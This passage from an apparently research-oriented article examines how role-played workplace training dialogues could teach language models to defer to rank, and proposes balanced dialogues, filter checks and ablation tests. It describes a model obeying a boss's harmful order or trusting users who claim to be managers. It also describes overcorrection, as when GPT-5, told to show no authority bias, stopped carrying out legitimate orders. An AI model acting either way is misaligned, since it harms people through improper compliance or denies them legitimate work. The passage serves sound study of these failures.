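**Nobody appears to have shown that this happens.** The argument combines separate findings. Simulated conversations contain gaps between ranks, including the small one in harmful compliance. Training can also teach manners that depend on rank, as Gohari Sadr and colleagues showed when they tuned Llama 3 to follow taarof, the Persian system of politeness. But they chose the right answers deliberately and tested the model on similar scenarios, so their result doesn't show that a model would pick up deference by accident or apply it to ordinary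 users.

Training a model to stay in character could make the problem harder to notice. Leins and colleagues cite a project that rewarded models for consistency and cut contradictions with the assigned persona by more than 55%. This training might make a simulated employee more realistic, but if its persona was obedient, the training would also reward it for obeying a bad order.

### Building and testing safer dialogues

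Training dialogues should balance how often bosses and subordinates are right, as well as how many of each appear. If the boss is right in 90% of the dialogues, a model can do well by always agreeing with the boss. The developer should write each disagreement in two versions, one in which the documents support the boss and one in which they support the subordinate. Rank then doesn't predict who is right, so the model has to rely on the documents.

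The dialogues should also distinguish facts from decisions. An employee can reasonably accept the boss's choice of who works on Saturday and still point out that a sales figure is wrong. Without examples of both accepting decisions and correcting errors, a model might learn to argue with every instruction or to believe every claim.

Some subordinates should refuse improper orders, give a reason and, if necessary, take the matter to someone more senior. The bosses' reactions should vary, because if every boss backs down after one objection, the model gets no examples of holding firm when the boss insists. It is just as important that subordinates carry out legitimate orders, because a model can also overcorrect, as GPT-5 did when Vijjini and colleagues told it to show no authority bias.

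The filter needs checking as well. A developer can count objections and refusals before and after the judge selects the dialogues, and have people read some of the rejected dialogues. In the invented example, these checks would reveal the missing objections before training began.

After training, the developer should test the old and new models on the same unseen disagreements and requests, as a boss, as a subordinate, as a peer and with no role. Some requests should be proper and others harmful. To check whether rank caused a change, the developer could train another copy of the old model on the same dialogues with the job titles removed. If only the model trained with titles becomes more deferential as a subordinate, it probably learned from the titles to play the role that way. If it also starts deferring to ordinary users who claim to be managers, the deference has spread beyond the role.
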